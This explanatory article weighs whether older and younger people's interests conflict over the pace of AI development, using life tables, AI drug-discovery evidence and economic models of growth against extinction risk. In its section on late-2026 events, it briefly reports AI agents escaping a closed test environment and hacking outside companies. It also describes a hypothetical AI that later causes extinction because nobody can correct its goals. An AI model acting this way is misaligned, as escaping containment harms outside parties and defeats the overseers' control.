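# Generational conflict between older and younger people over the pace of AI

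## Why age could divide people over the speed of AI

The generational conflict over artificial intelligence (AI) is a supposed clash of interests between older and younger people over how fast companies and governments should develop it. Faster development could bring new medical treatments soon enough to save people who are now old. It could also make a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe would take more years of life from the young, because they have more left. Writers dispute whether these interests really conflict, and whether old and young people actually disagree is a separate question. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom formally analyzes the case for speed and compares building very advanced AI to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

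An American woman of 80 has a remaining life expectancy of roughly nine years, and an American man of 25 has one of roughly 55 years. These figures are averages that assume present conditions continue. The mortality hazard, or yearly rate of death at a given age, is about 0.1% in the United States at age 20, not much higher at 25, and 5% to 6% at 80.

Suppose a cure for the main diseases of old age arrives ten years later than it could have. If the woman's annual risk of death stayed at 5.5%, she would have a 43% chance of dying during the wait. Her actual chance is higher because her risk rises as she ages. The man's chance of dying in the same ten years is between 1% and 2%.

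The man has more to lose from a catastrophe. Catastrophe risk is the probability that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. Some writers call it p(doom), and most of them have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. At a catastrophe risk of 10%, the man loses a tenth of his remaining 55 years, or 5.5 expected years of life, while the woman loses a tenth of her remaining nine, or 0.9 years.

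Suppose the two of them must choose between launching a superintelligence today and launching it in a year. It will either kill everyone or quickly deliver the cure, and a year of extra safety work would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The woman has a 5% to 6% chance of dying during that year, which is more than the risk she would avoid by waiting, so she does better with the early launch. The man's chance of dying that year is only about 0.1%, so he does better by waiting. Their interests conflict only if a year of work lowers the risk by between about 0.1 and 5.5 points. If it lowers the risk by more than that, both gain from the delay, and if it lowers the risk by less, neither does. Nobody knows how fast the risk would fall.

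The example leaves out a lot. Ordinary drug research, or AI well short of superintelligence, might produce the cure anyway. Even after an early launch, the cure might come too late for an 80-year-old. The mortality figures are also much more reliable than the catastrophe figures, because statisticians calculate mortality hazards from death records, while any estimate of catastrophe risk is somebody's judgement about an event that has never happened.

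It also leaves out everyone who is not yet alive. On the person-affecting view, people should judge a choice only by its effects on those who already exist. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*, says this view favours speed because people alive now are at risk of dying within the next century and advanced technology may save them. If possible future people count too, their number far outweighs both the woman's nine years and the man's 55, and the difference between those two matters much less. The conflict between generations is therefore sharpest under the person-affecting view. Bostrom uses that view in his analysis without claiming that it is the whole of ethics. In the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted to an online forum, he warns that important factors outside it affect which timeline would be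 best.

Years of life also differ in quality. Health economists account for this with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which weights each year by how healthy the person is. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with a serious illness might count as 0.6. If the woman's nine remaining years have an average weight of 0.7, she has 6.3 QALYs left. Counting in QALYs lowers what she would lose in a catastrophe and raises what she could gain from a treatment that restored her health as well as prolonging her life, so it tends to give her more reason to favour faster AI development.

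### Interests, opinions and moral weight

People debating age and AI often confuse three questions: what is in each age group's interest, what each group says it wants, and how much each group's interest should count.

The discussion so far concerns people's interests, which may differ from what they want. Hazards, cures and risks determine what would leave an 80-year-old woman better off, but she may be wrong about this or never have thought about it. Opinion surveys and elections give evidence of what people want. She may want slow development because she distrusts the companies or because she has grandchildren, and neither reason means she has miscalculated.

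The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he answered Bostrom, brings his own age into his argument against speed. Judged only by yearly risk of death, he has more to gain from haste than a 25-year-old, because his risk is several times higher. Yet in *full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. This view need not conflict with his interest, since haste is bad for him too if the danger is as large and near as he believes. He and Bostrom disagree about the size of the risk and about what an argument for speed may leave out, and such disagreements can easily matter more than a fifty-year difference in age.

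How much each person's interest should count is a moral question that neither surveys nor the numbers in the example can answer. The man's death is about six times as great a loss as the woman's if every year of life counts equally, but the two deaths are equally bad if every person counts equally.

People make mistakes when they confuse these questions. A commentator who reasons that old people will vote for fast AI because they would gain from it is treating an interest as an opinion. A pollster who finds that old people prefer caution has not shown that caution is good for them. A majority for either course does not settle whether a year of life at 80 should count for as much as a year at 25.

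### Age effects and cohort effects

Suppose a survey in 2026 finds that 80-year-olds trust AI less than 25-year-olds do. People may grow warier of new tools as they get older. This would be an age effect, and today's 25-year-olds would be just as wary when they reach 80. Or the gap could be a cohort effect, a difference due to when people were born. For example, people born in 1946 may distrust AI because they spent most of their working lives without the internet. In that case, the distrust would disappear as that generation dies.

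Researchers cannot separate the effects of age and generation with a single survey, because everyone in it who is 80 was born at about the same time. They have to repeat the question over decades and follow each generation as it ages. Even then, an event that changes everybody's mind at once, such as a serious accident, can make the two effects hard to distinguish.

The distinction affects how long a conflict would last. The woman's high mortality hazard is mostly an age effect, since anyone who reaches 80 will face a similar one unless medicine improves. With most public policies, this makes differences between old and young easier to accept. A 25-year-old who pays for other people's pensions, for example, can expect to receive one later. But superintelligence would be launched only once, so someone who is 25 at the time would never face the choice at 80.

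### The dispute over pace in late 2026

In the summer of 2026, the people who build the most advanced AI systems began asking for a way to slow down. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts. A week later employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but did not ask for a pause. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training,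 on models meant for release, for two weeks while it tightened its security and monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had signed the letter, went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed independent safety reviewers inside the companies, then common standards for the industry in democratic countries, and eventually global agreements, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 30 November it publicly acknowledged the "real competitive cost" of that pause and proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence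 Control Question* (2026) reports. The same day Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He still opposes a full stop, which WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first.

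President Donald Trump has refused to slow AI development, mainly, he says, because of competition with China. Two days after Amodei's September essay, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). At the end of that month, he and leading technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards with independent audits. On 9 November he signalled openness to guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later, however, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes his argument about China. It puts Chinese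 developers six or seven months behind and argues that they keep up partly by learning from American models, so an American slowdown would slow them too. Democrats will lead Congress from January, and Senator Bernie Sanders plans several AI bills and wants a ban on developing superintelligence, but Trump can veto whatever passes, as McQue reported in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026). In early December Trump still favoured voluntary safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). The same article cites a September poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly.

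Age plays little part in these arguments, and the people making them do not divide by age. Trump, who is 80, wants no slowdown, while Sanders, who is 85, wants the strictest limit of anyone named here. Amodei and Altman, both in their forties, are somewhere between.

The delays that the companies have chosen are also short compared with the ten years in the example. At a hazard of 5.5% a year, an 80-year-old has about a 0.6% chance of dying in six weeks. Amodei also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every leading laboratory, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and her chance of dying in 90 days is about 1.4%. These figures are upper limits on the risk from a single delay, because delaying training by six weeks may delay medical progress by less. *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether the six weeks mean much at all, since no outsider saw the original schedule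 and Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October. By contrast, a ban like the one Sanders wants would, for as long as it held, protect both the 25-year-old and the 80-year-old from a catastrophe but withhold any treatment that only superintelligence could supply. The 25-year-old might well outlive the ban, but the 80-year-old could not count on doing so with about nine years left.

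## Who gains from faster medicine: AI drug discovery and the arithmetic of age

The argument that old people should want fast AI assumes that they have the most to gain from medical progress. This is not obvious, because preventing a death at 20 saves far more years of life than preventing one at 80. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives an American of 20 a 0.07% chance of dying within the year and an average of 59.7 years left. An American of 80 has a 4.6% chance of dying within the year, a little below the 5% to 6% in the earlier example, and an average of 9.4 years left.

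The years of life an average person stands to lose to death this year equal their risk of dying this year multiplied by their remaining life expectancy. That is 0.043 years at age 20 and ten times as much, 0.43 years, at age 80, because the risk rises about 65-fold between those ages while remaining life expectancy falls only to about a sixth. If a treatment cut everyone's risk of death by 10% for one year, a 20-year-old would gain about 1.6 days of life on average, a 40-year-old 3.3 days and an 80-year-old 16 days. Newborns would also gain about 16 days, because the first year of life is unusually dangerous, while a ten-year-old would gain about six hours.

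### Why the product rises with age

In *Can AI Do Formal Demography?* (2026), the demographers Goldstein and Wachter give a short proof that this product rises with age under fairly ordinary conditions. The AI model Claude proposed the proof, and Wachter checked the derivation.

Let μ be the hazard at a given age and e the remaining life expectancy. The proof uses the reciprocal, 1/μ, which is how much longer a person would live on average if her hazard stayed at its present level. This would be about 1,400 years for a 20-year-old (also the life expectancy that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch of superintelligence), 460 years for a 40-year-old and 22 years for an 80-year-old. These figures fall steeply at first and then level off, so their curve is convex.

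A person's actual remaining life expectancy equals the average of 1/μ over the ages at which people now her age will die. A convex curve never drops below a straight line that continues its present slope. Goldstein and Wachter average that line over the same ages at death and obtain a minimum for remaining life expectancy:

e ≥ 1/(μ + r)

Here r is the rate at which the hazard is growing, about 0.1 a year in their examples. They then need to know how life expectancy changes as a person ages. Each year that she lives through uses up one year, but surviving it also removes the chance that she would have died in it, which gives back μe. Remaining life expectancy therefore changes at the rate μe − 1. From this, the product μe changes with age at the rate

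μ × [e(μ + r) − 1]

The minimum above guarantees that the bracket is never negative, so the product cannot fall.

The proof works wherever 1/μ is convex at all later ages. This condition holds if the death rate rises by a constant percentage with each year of age, as human mortality roughly does in later adulthood. The result can fail where many people die of causes unrelated to age. In one of Goldstein and Wachter's examples, such causes kill 0.5% of people a year, and the product falls until about age 34. If they kill 2% a year, the product falls until about age 52.

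Goldstein, Cassidy and Wachter (2021) found in *Vaccinating the Oldest Against Covid-19* that vaccinating the oldest people first saved both the most lives and the most years of life in the United States, Germany and South Korea. Many people had expected that vaccinating a middle age group would save the most years of life, because the very old had so few left. But the death rate from COVID-19 rose by about 11% with each year of age. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that doses for people in their nineties would therefore save three times as many lives as the same doses for people in their eighties.

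That finding assumes that the vaccine cuts risk by the same proportion at every age and that the disease's death rate is proportional to overall mortality. Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and Myrskylä (2021), in *Optimal vaccination age varies across countries*, replied that the best age to vaccinate differs between countries. They accept that the second assumption may hold for illnesses in which frailty drives mortality.

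Many treatments that AI might produce would favor older people less than a vaccine does in a pandemic. Preventive drugs and cancer screening pay off only after a delay, and Goldstein and Wachter point out that older people are less likely to live long enough to benefit. Surgery becomes more dangerous with age, and a transplanted organ may outlast an elderly recipient. If AI mainly improved prevention, older people's advantage would be smaller than the ratio of 16 days to 1.6.

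The advantage also depends on the treatment cutting risk by the same percentage at every age. If it cut risk by the same number of percentage points instead, the young would gain more, because each death prevented among them saves more years. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* compares vaccines against two imagined pandemics, one that kills mostly old people, as COVID-19 did, and one that kills many young adults, as the 1918 influenza did. For a similar one-year fall in the death rate, the vaccine that protects young adults adds more life expectancy. An AI catastrophe would raise everyone's risk of death by the same number of percentage points, so the young would lose more years.

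### Faster progress or better medicine in the end

Treatments usually stay available once people have them, so a cut in deaths that lasts one year is a poor model of medical progress. The table below uses 2024 death rates to compare the one-year cut with a permanent one. Its last column gives the life expectancy a person would lose if the permanent cut came ten years late.

| Age | Gain from a 10% cut in deaths for one year | Gain from a permanent 10% cut | Loss if the permanent cut comes ten years late |
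|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 days | 1.2 years | about 20 days |
| 40 | 3.3 days | 1.1 years | about 40 days |
| 80 | 16 days | 0.6 years | about 150 days |

The permanent cut gives the 20-year-old about twice as many extra years as the 80-year-old. Most of the 20-year-old's benefit comes late in life, when her risk of dying is high, so a ten-year delay removes under 5% of her gain but about 70% of the 80-year-old's. Old people therefore have the most to gain from faster progress, while young people have more years to gain from the level that medicine eventually reaches. If a ten-year pause in AI held back such a treatment, the 80-year-old would lose seven or eight times as much life as the 20-year-old, but the 20-year-old would lose more under a permanent ban that meant nobody ever found it.

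The 80-year-old gains more as a share of remaining life. The permanent cut lengthens hers by about 6% and the 20-year-old's by about 2%.

Cures for the illnesses of very old age also seem less valuable to people at the start of life. At 2024 death rates, 59% of newborns would reach 80 and 26% would reach 90. A treatment that works only at 90 adds little to life expectancy at birth because most people die before they can use it. It may still add a great deal for someone already 90. Goldstein and Wachter argue that the gain to people alive at a given age is the right measure when deciding whom to treat. A person choosing which research to fund for her own later life might reasonably use the gain in life expectancy at birth instead.

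### What a longer life is worth at different ages

Economists also value these gains in money, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Suppose workers want an extra $500 a year to accept a job that adds a one in 10,000 chance of dying. Ten thousand such workers would together receive $5 million for one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life.

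*The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) uses wages and spending to estimate how the value of life changes with age, assuming an average of $6.3 million for people aged 25 to 55. In their model, the value of a person's remaining life peaks at about $7 million near age 30, then falls to $5 million at 50 and $2 million by 70. A year of life is worth most at about 50, when it exceeds $350,000, and less than half as much by 80. This later decline in yearly value is based on evidence that people spend less after 50, which Murphy and Topel attribute partly to worsening health.

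At these values and the 2024 hazards, a one-year 10% cut in deaths is worth roughly $900 to a 30-year-old, $1,950 to a 50-year-old and $3,600 to a 70-year-old, so the old still gain most. However, *The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha, 2024), a later study, puts the value of an older person's life much lower. It estimates about $1 million at age 67, based on how much Americans over 66 spend on medical care that lowers their risk of death. The same cut would then be worth only about $1,500 to a 67-year-old, less than the figure for a 50-year-old. The comparison is loose because the two studies use different methods and the dollars of different years, but it shows that the ranking of ages by dollar value is less certain than the ranking by days of life gained.

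When medical progress is permanent, middle-aged people gain the most in dollar terms. Murphy and Topel find that progress against a disease is worth most to people approaching the age at which it usually begins. Young people must wait decades for the benefit, and the model gives less weight to distant years. At 3.5% a year, the rate Murphy and Topel apply to future births, a year of life 50 years away counts for about 18% of a year now. Americans' longevity gains between 1970 and 2000 were worth most to people aged 40 to 60, and men of 50 gained the most, about $460,000 each.

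Those figures exclude the cost of treatment. When Murphy and Topel subtracted the growth in health spending over the same period, they found that for women over 65 and men over 85, the extra spending exceeded the value of the added years on average. Their calculation left out improvements in the quality of life, which may have been worth more than the added years. The result is still a reason for caution about the case for speed, because an expensive treatment can lengthen old people's lives and cost more than the extra years are worth.

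Murphy and Topel value a permanent 10% cut in deaths from all causes at $18.5 trillion for present and future Americans. They also find that each cure makes others more valuable, because someone saved from heart disease lives long enough to benefit from progress against cancer. AI that sped up research on many diseases at once would therefore be worth more than the same cures valued separately.

### How soon AI medicine could arrive

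How much people who are now old will benefit depends on how soon new treatments arrive, and leaders of AI companies have predicted very early dates. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what AI could do for the world, Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins with AI, said on *60 Minutes* in 2025 that an end to all disease might be possible within about a decade. Both men know the field well, and both run companies that would profit if investors and governments believed them. Even on Amodei's schedule, many old people would die before they could benefit. At 2024 death rates, 26% of 80-year-olds die within five years and 56% within ten.

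Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how far AI has shortened drug discovery. The disease scars the lungs, mostly in older people, and gets steadily worse. PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account from the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the main trial, reports that patients survive three to four years on average after diagnosis and that existing drugs slow the damage without stopping it. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, developed rentosertib using AI at two stages. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes how one system analysed gene activity and picked out an enzyme called TNIK as a target, and a generative system then designed molecules to block it.

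It took about 18 months to go from choosing the target to selecting a molecule for further testing, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. The company then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

The next trial, a phase 2a study in China, gave the drug to patients for the first time. The researchers randomly assigned 71 adults to four groups of about 18. Three groups took rentosertib, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the fourth took a placebo. Treatment lasted up to 12 weeks, and patients could keep taking their usual medicines. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as safe and well tolerated, with rare side effects that included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium.

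The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, it rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the group on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. With so few patients, both averages are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the difference between the groups at 119 ml, with a range from about −10 to 250 ml, so the result is encouraging but could still be due to chance. Patients on the highest dose also reported improvements in their coughing, but the evidence on their quality of life was largely inconclusive.

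The trial's results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues), which notes that few new drugs discovered or designed by AI had reached human trials. None had passed clinical testing, according to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, so none had been approved. The company has since planned a phase 3 trial, the large study that regulators normally require before approval. Rentosertib would also have to compete with two older drugs that are about to become cheaper as their patents expire, according to Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*. In October 2026 *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review of research on the disease, still treated rentosertib's effectiveness as unconfirmed.

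Sceptics argue that trials and human biology set the pace of medicine, and that faster discovery changes little. The US Food and Drug Administration says phase 1 trials typically last several months, phase 2 trials several months to two years, and phase 3 trials one to four years. A trial of a drug meant to protect the lungs has to run long enough for patients without it to deteriorate, and AI cannot speed up that decline. Lung fibrosis research supports the sceptics, since earlier drug targets looked promising in the laboratory but did not lead to effective treatments.

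The difficulty is greatest for a drug meant to reduce deaths in general. A trial with two equal groups needs about 2,800 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% cut in the death rate at the usual standard of proof. At age 60, that means following about 340,000 people for a year, or 34,000 for roughly ten years. At age 80, following about 65,000 people for a year would be enough, because a larger share of them die each year.

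Amodei accepts in his essay that experiments on living things take time, but he argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The arithmetic supports this. A trial of a drug that halved the death rate would need only about 65 deaths, which would occur within a year among fewer than 2,000 people aged 80. His disagreement with the sceptics is largely about whether AI will find treatments with very large effects, and rentosertib's results so far don't show whether it will.

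Older people would benefit even if AI sped up only the design of drugs. Insilico says it now takes an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a molecule ready for further testing, which is 17 to 35 months less than the industry average of two and a half to four years. The company's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* says the whole process often takes more than ten years. If it takes exactly ten years without AI, and everything after the design stage takes as long as before, the time saved would raise an 80-year-old's chance of living to see a drug that researchers start work on today from 44% to between 53% and 62%, while a 20-year-old's chance would stay at about 99%.

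## Charles Jones's model of economic growth against extinction risk, with ages added

Wealth, like medicine, is a gain that might justify taking a risk with AI. Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford University, modeled this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published as a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He imagines a planner who decides for everyone and wants the greatest total welfare. The planner can run an AI that makes consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grow by 10% a year, but each year of running it carries a 1% risk of human extinction. The growth figure is optimistic, since American incomes have grown by about 2% a year over the past 150 years, and Jones says he made up the risk figure.

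The planner chooses how many years to run the AI. The model simplifies the mathematics by having all the growth and risk arrive at once. If g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and T the number of years, humanity survives with probability exp(−δT), and the survivors consume c = c₀ × exp(gT) forever, where c₀ is consumption today.

One more year of running the AI brings a gain of g in consumption and a probability δ of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

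v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the welfare a person gets from a year at consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra welfare from consuming slightly more. The planner should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is now about 6. With 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption. If the yearly risk were 2%, g/δ would be 5, which is less than the current v, and the planner would never switch the AI on.

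### Why wealth justifies so little risk

The length of the run depends on how fast v rises as people grow richer. Jones uses a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

The parameter γ measures risk aversion, and the higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. Jones sets ū so that v equals 6 today. The table gives his results for a yearly risk of 1%.

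| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If today's consumption is set to 1 and γ is 2, a year of life gives welfare of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, so a year today is worth 6. Doubling consumption raises this to 6.5, and doubling it again raises it to 6.75. No amount of wealth can raise it above 7, which is only a sixth more than today, while extinction would eliminate all of it. With log utility, every doubling adds the same amount, so welfare has no ceiling, and this is why the planner will accept a one-in-three risk of killing everyone.

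Most estimates of γ from people's ordinary choices about money are above 1, which favours the cautious results. But nobody knows whether these estimates also describe how people feel about extinction.

Age makes no difference in this version of the model. Extinction would take all of a person's remaining years, and growth would enrich those same years, so the number of years left cancels out. A 20-year-old and an 80-year-old with the same income and the same γ would stop the AI at the same moment. Income and attitudes to risk do make a difference. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average would want to run the AI for about 11 years, while someone who consumes twice the average would not start it. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones warns that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be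 more willing to gamble than the average person.

### Trading lives for lives

In a second version of the model, the planner makes a single choice between adopting the AI permanently and never using it. Adoption kills everyone immediately with probability δ. If people survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, and the AI may also lower the death rate. The planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive in each future year, giving less weight to later years. The highest risk worth taking is

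δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

where U is the total welfare if nobody dies in the gamble. Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year without AI. With γ at 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would justify only 7.1%.

If the AI also halves the death rate, the cut-off for 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29%. With γ at 3, it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. There is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve a year of life, but that limit doesn't apply to the value of living more years. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units".

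Most of the jump comes from a lower discount rate. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year for the death rate and by another 1% for the combined effect of impatience and new births. At 2% a year, a constant, permanent benefit is worth 50 times its yearly amount. Halving the death rate lowers the discount rate to 1.5%, which raises the multiple to 67. A 25% risk of losing everything would bring the expected multiple back down to 50, so the planner would accept about that much risk for the medical gain alone.

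Giving more weight to future generations can make the planner more or less cautious, depending on whether AI lowers the death rate. With γ at 2 and an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich, the extra weight lowers the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the AI halves the death rate. Jones explains that future people would benefit from longer lives too. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles, and a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% for that. Such a planner treats a larger population as a gain in itself, which the person-affecting view rejects.

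### The cut-offs at 20 and at 80

Everyone in Jones's model has the same 1% chance of dying each year. A 20-year-old and an 80-year-old both expect to live another 100 years, so they would gain and lose equally from AI, and the model can't represent a conflict between generations.

Working out what is best for one person means changing the calculation to leave out future births and use a realistic death rate. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, derive that someone who cares only about her own life discounts the future at her yearly risk of dying from any cause, including extinction. The figures below add 1% a year to this rate for ordinary impatience and set γ at 2.

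The simplest approach is to replace the 1% death rate in Jones's formula with annual rates of 0.1% for the young person and 5.5% for the old one. If the AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate, the cut-off falls from 29% to about 8% for the young person and rises to about 47% for the old one. These figures exaggerate the gap, because a constant death rate of 0.1% implies that the young person would live another 1,000 years on average.

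The next table instead lets each person's risk rise with age, using approximate American death rates for 2024.

| What the AI brings if it does not kill everyone | Jones's planner | Aged 20 | Aged 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | about 6% | about 5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | about 9% | about 13% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29% | about 14% | about 32% |

If AI only raises growth, the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old nearly agree, though the 20-year-old is slightly more willing to gamble because she has time for the growth to build up. Infinite consumption appeals more to the 80-year-old, because the 20-year-old can expect decades of ordinary growth even without AI, while the 80-year-old will miss most of it. Jones notes that a higher death rate raises the cut-off in this case.

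Medical advances would divide the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old much more. Halving the death rate at every age would add about seven and a half years to the 20-year-old's remaining 60, and about four to the 80-year-old's remaining nine. The 20-year-old would accept an extinction risk of up to 14% and the 80-year-old up to 32%, so they would disagree about any risk in between.

That gap depends on the treatments arriving immediately. If the death rate halved only ten years after the launch, the 80-year-old's cut-off would drop to about 15%, while the 20-year-old's would stay near 14%. In the model, therefore, old people have a strong reason to take greater risks than young people only if AI medicine works within a few years.

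### What a pause would cost each age

Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Tom Houlden added that option to Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good.

Jones's first version assumes no growth without AI, which makes the AI look better than it should. Houlden first changes this to allow 2% growth when the AI is not running. In one case, the change cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner never starts the AI.

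Jones then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30% a year. The pause helps only if extra consumption loses its value fairly slowly and either the planner is patient or the risk falls by the larger amount. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%, but in other cases it lowers that value by around 0.4% because people have to wait for the growth. A cautious planner who sees little value in extra wealth benefits less from making the AI safer, because they would run it only briefly anyway.

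When the planner can choose how long to pause, Houlden assumes that each year of waiting lowers the risk by 10% or 20%. His original results include pauses of five years, which lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and 13 years, which lower it to 0.27%. They also suggest that most planners should not pause at all. Houlden added a correction on 14 August 2025 because his code had sometimes settled on an answer that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds that a pause is worthwhile in more cases than the original table shows.

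Houlden's planner, like Jones's, does not distinguish between ages. Only about 27% of 80-year-olds would live through a 13-year pause, so a pause the planner would choose could still leave most of them worse off if the delayed AI would have brought useful treatments.

### A much lower estimate of acceptable risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first posted in 2025), Growiec and Prettner find that a planner should accept far less risk than Jones's figures suggest. They study AI that does all economically valuable work better than people and takes over the main decisions in society. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without this AI and by 30% with it. In their preferred case, with a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is 45% with log utility and about 0.001% with a risk aversion of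 2.

The very low figures depend on how Growiec and Prettner value life. They measure consumption in multiples of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If people consume $40,000 a year, as in Jones's model, the minimum is less than a dollar a year. People are then already so close to the ceiling on welfare that more wealth is worth almost nothing to them. In the preferred case, a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six years in Jones's model. Using Jones's value with everything else unchanged would raise the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. The paper gives good reason to think that risk aversion matters a great deal, but its 0.28% figure is a weak guide to how much risk people should accept.

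Growiec and Prettner also discuss Jones's case in which AI lowers mortality. They treat it as a fall in the risk of extinction from other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and argue that this risk is tiny compared with the danger from AI. Their argument does not address the situation of the 80-year-old, whose risk of dying soon comes mostly from ordinary diseases. A planner who cares about the survival of humanity can disregard her death because someone else will be born, but that gives her no reason to disregard it herself.

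For comparing ages, the paper's most useful addition is a delayed catastrophe. An AI might serve people well at first and cause their extinction 50 years later, because its goals no longer suit changed conditions and nobody can correct them. In the preferred case, with almost no immediate danger, the planner accepts a 1.2% risk of this. An 80-year-old who cared only about herself could ignore that risk, since she would almost certainly be dead by then. A 20-year-old has about a 78% chance of living another 50 years, and if the catastrophe were certain to happen then, it would reduce her life expectancy by about 12 years. Their interests would conflict more over this danger than over an immediate one, which would threaten them both.

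### Models with several generations

Economists often study conflicts between age groups, such as those over pensions and public debt, with overlapping-generations models, in which people born at different times are alive at the same time. No published model of this kind seems to combine AI risk with death rates that rise with age.

*The Paradox of Doom* has the closest model. Growiec and Prettner start from the economist Olivier Blanchard's "perpetual youth" model, in which people are born and die at different times but their risk of death never changes with age. They add a constant yearly risk of extinction. For a selfish person, the two risks have the same effect because either one could end her life. They differ for someone who cares about her descendants, because her children can carry on the family after she dies but not after extinction. If births exactly replace deaths, a family that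 values all its generations equally discounts the future only for the risk of extinction.

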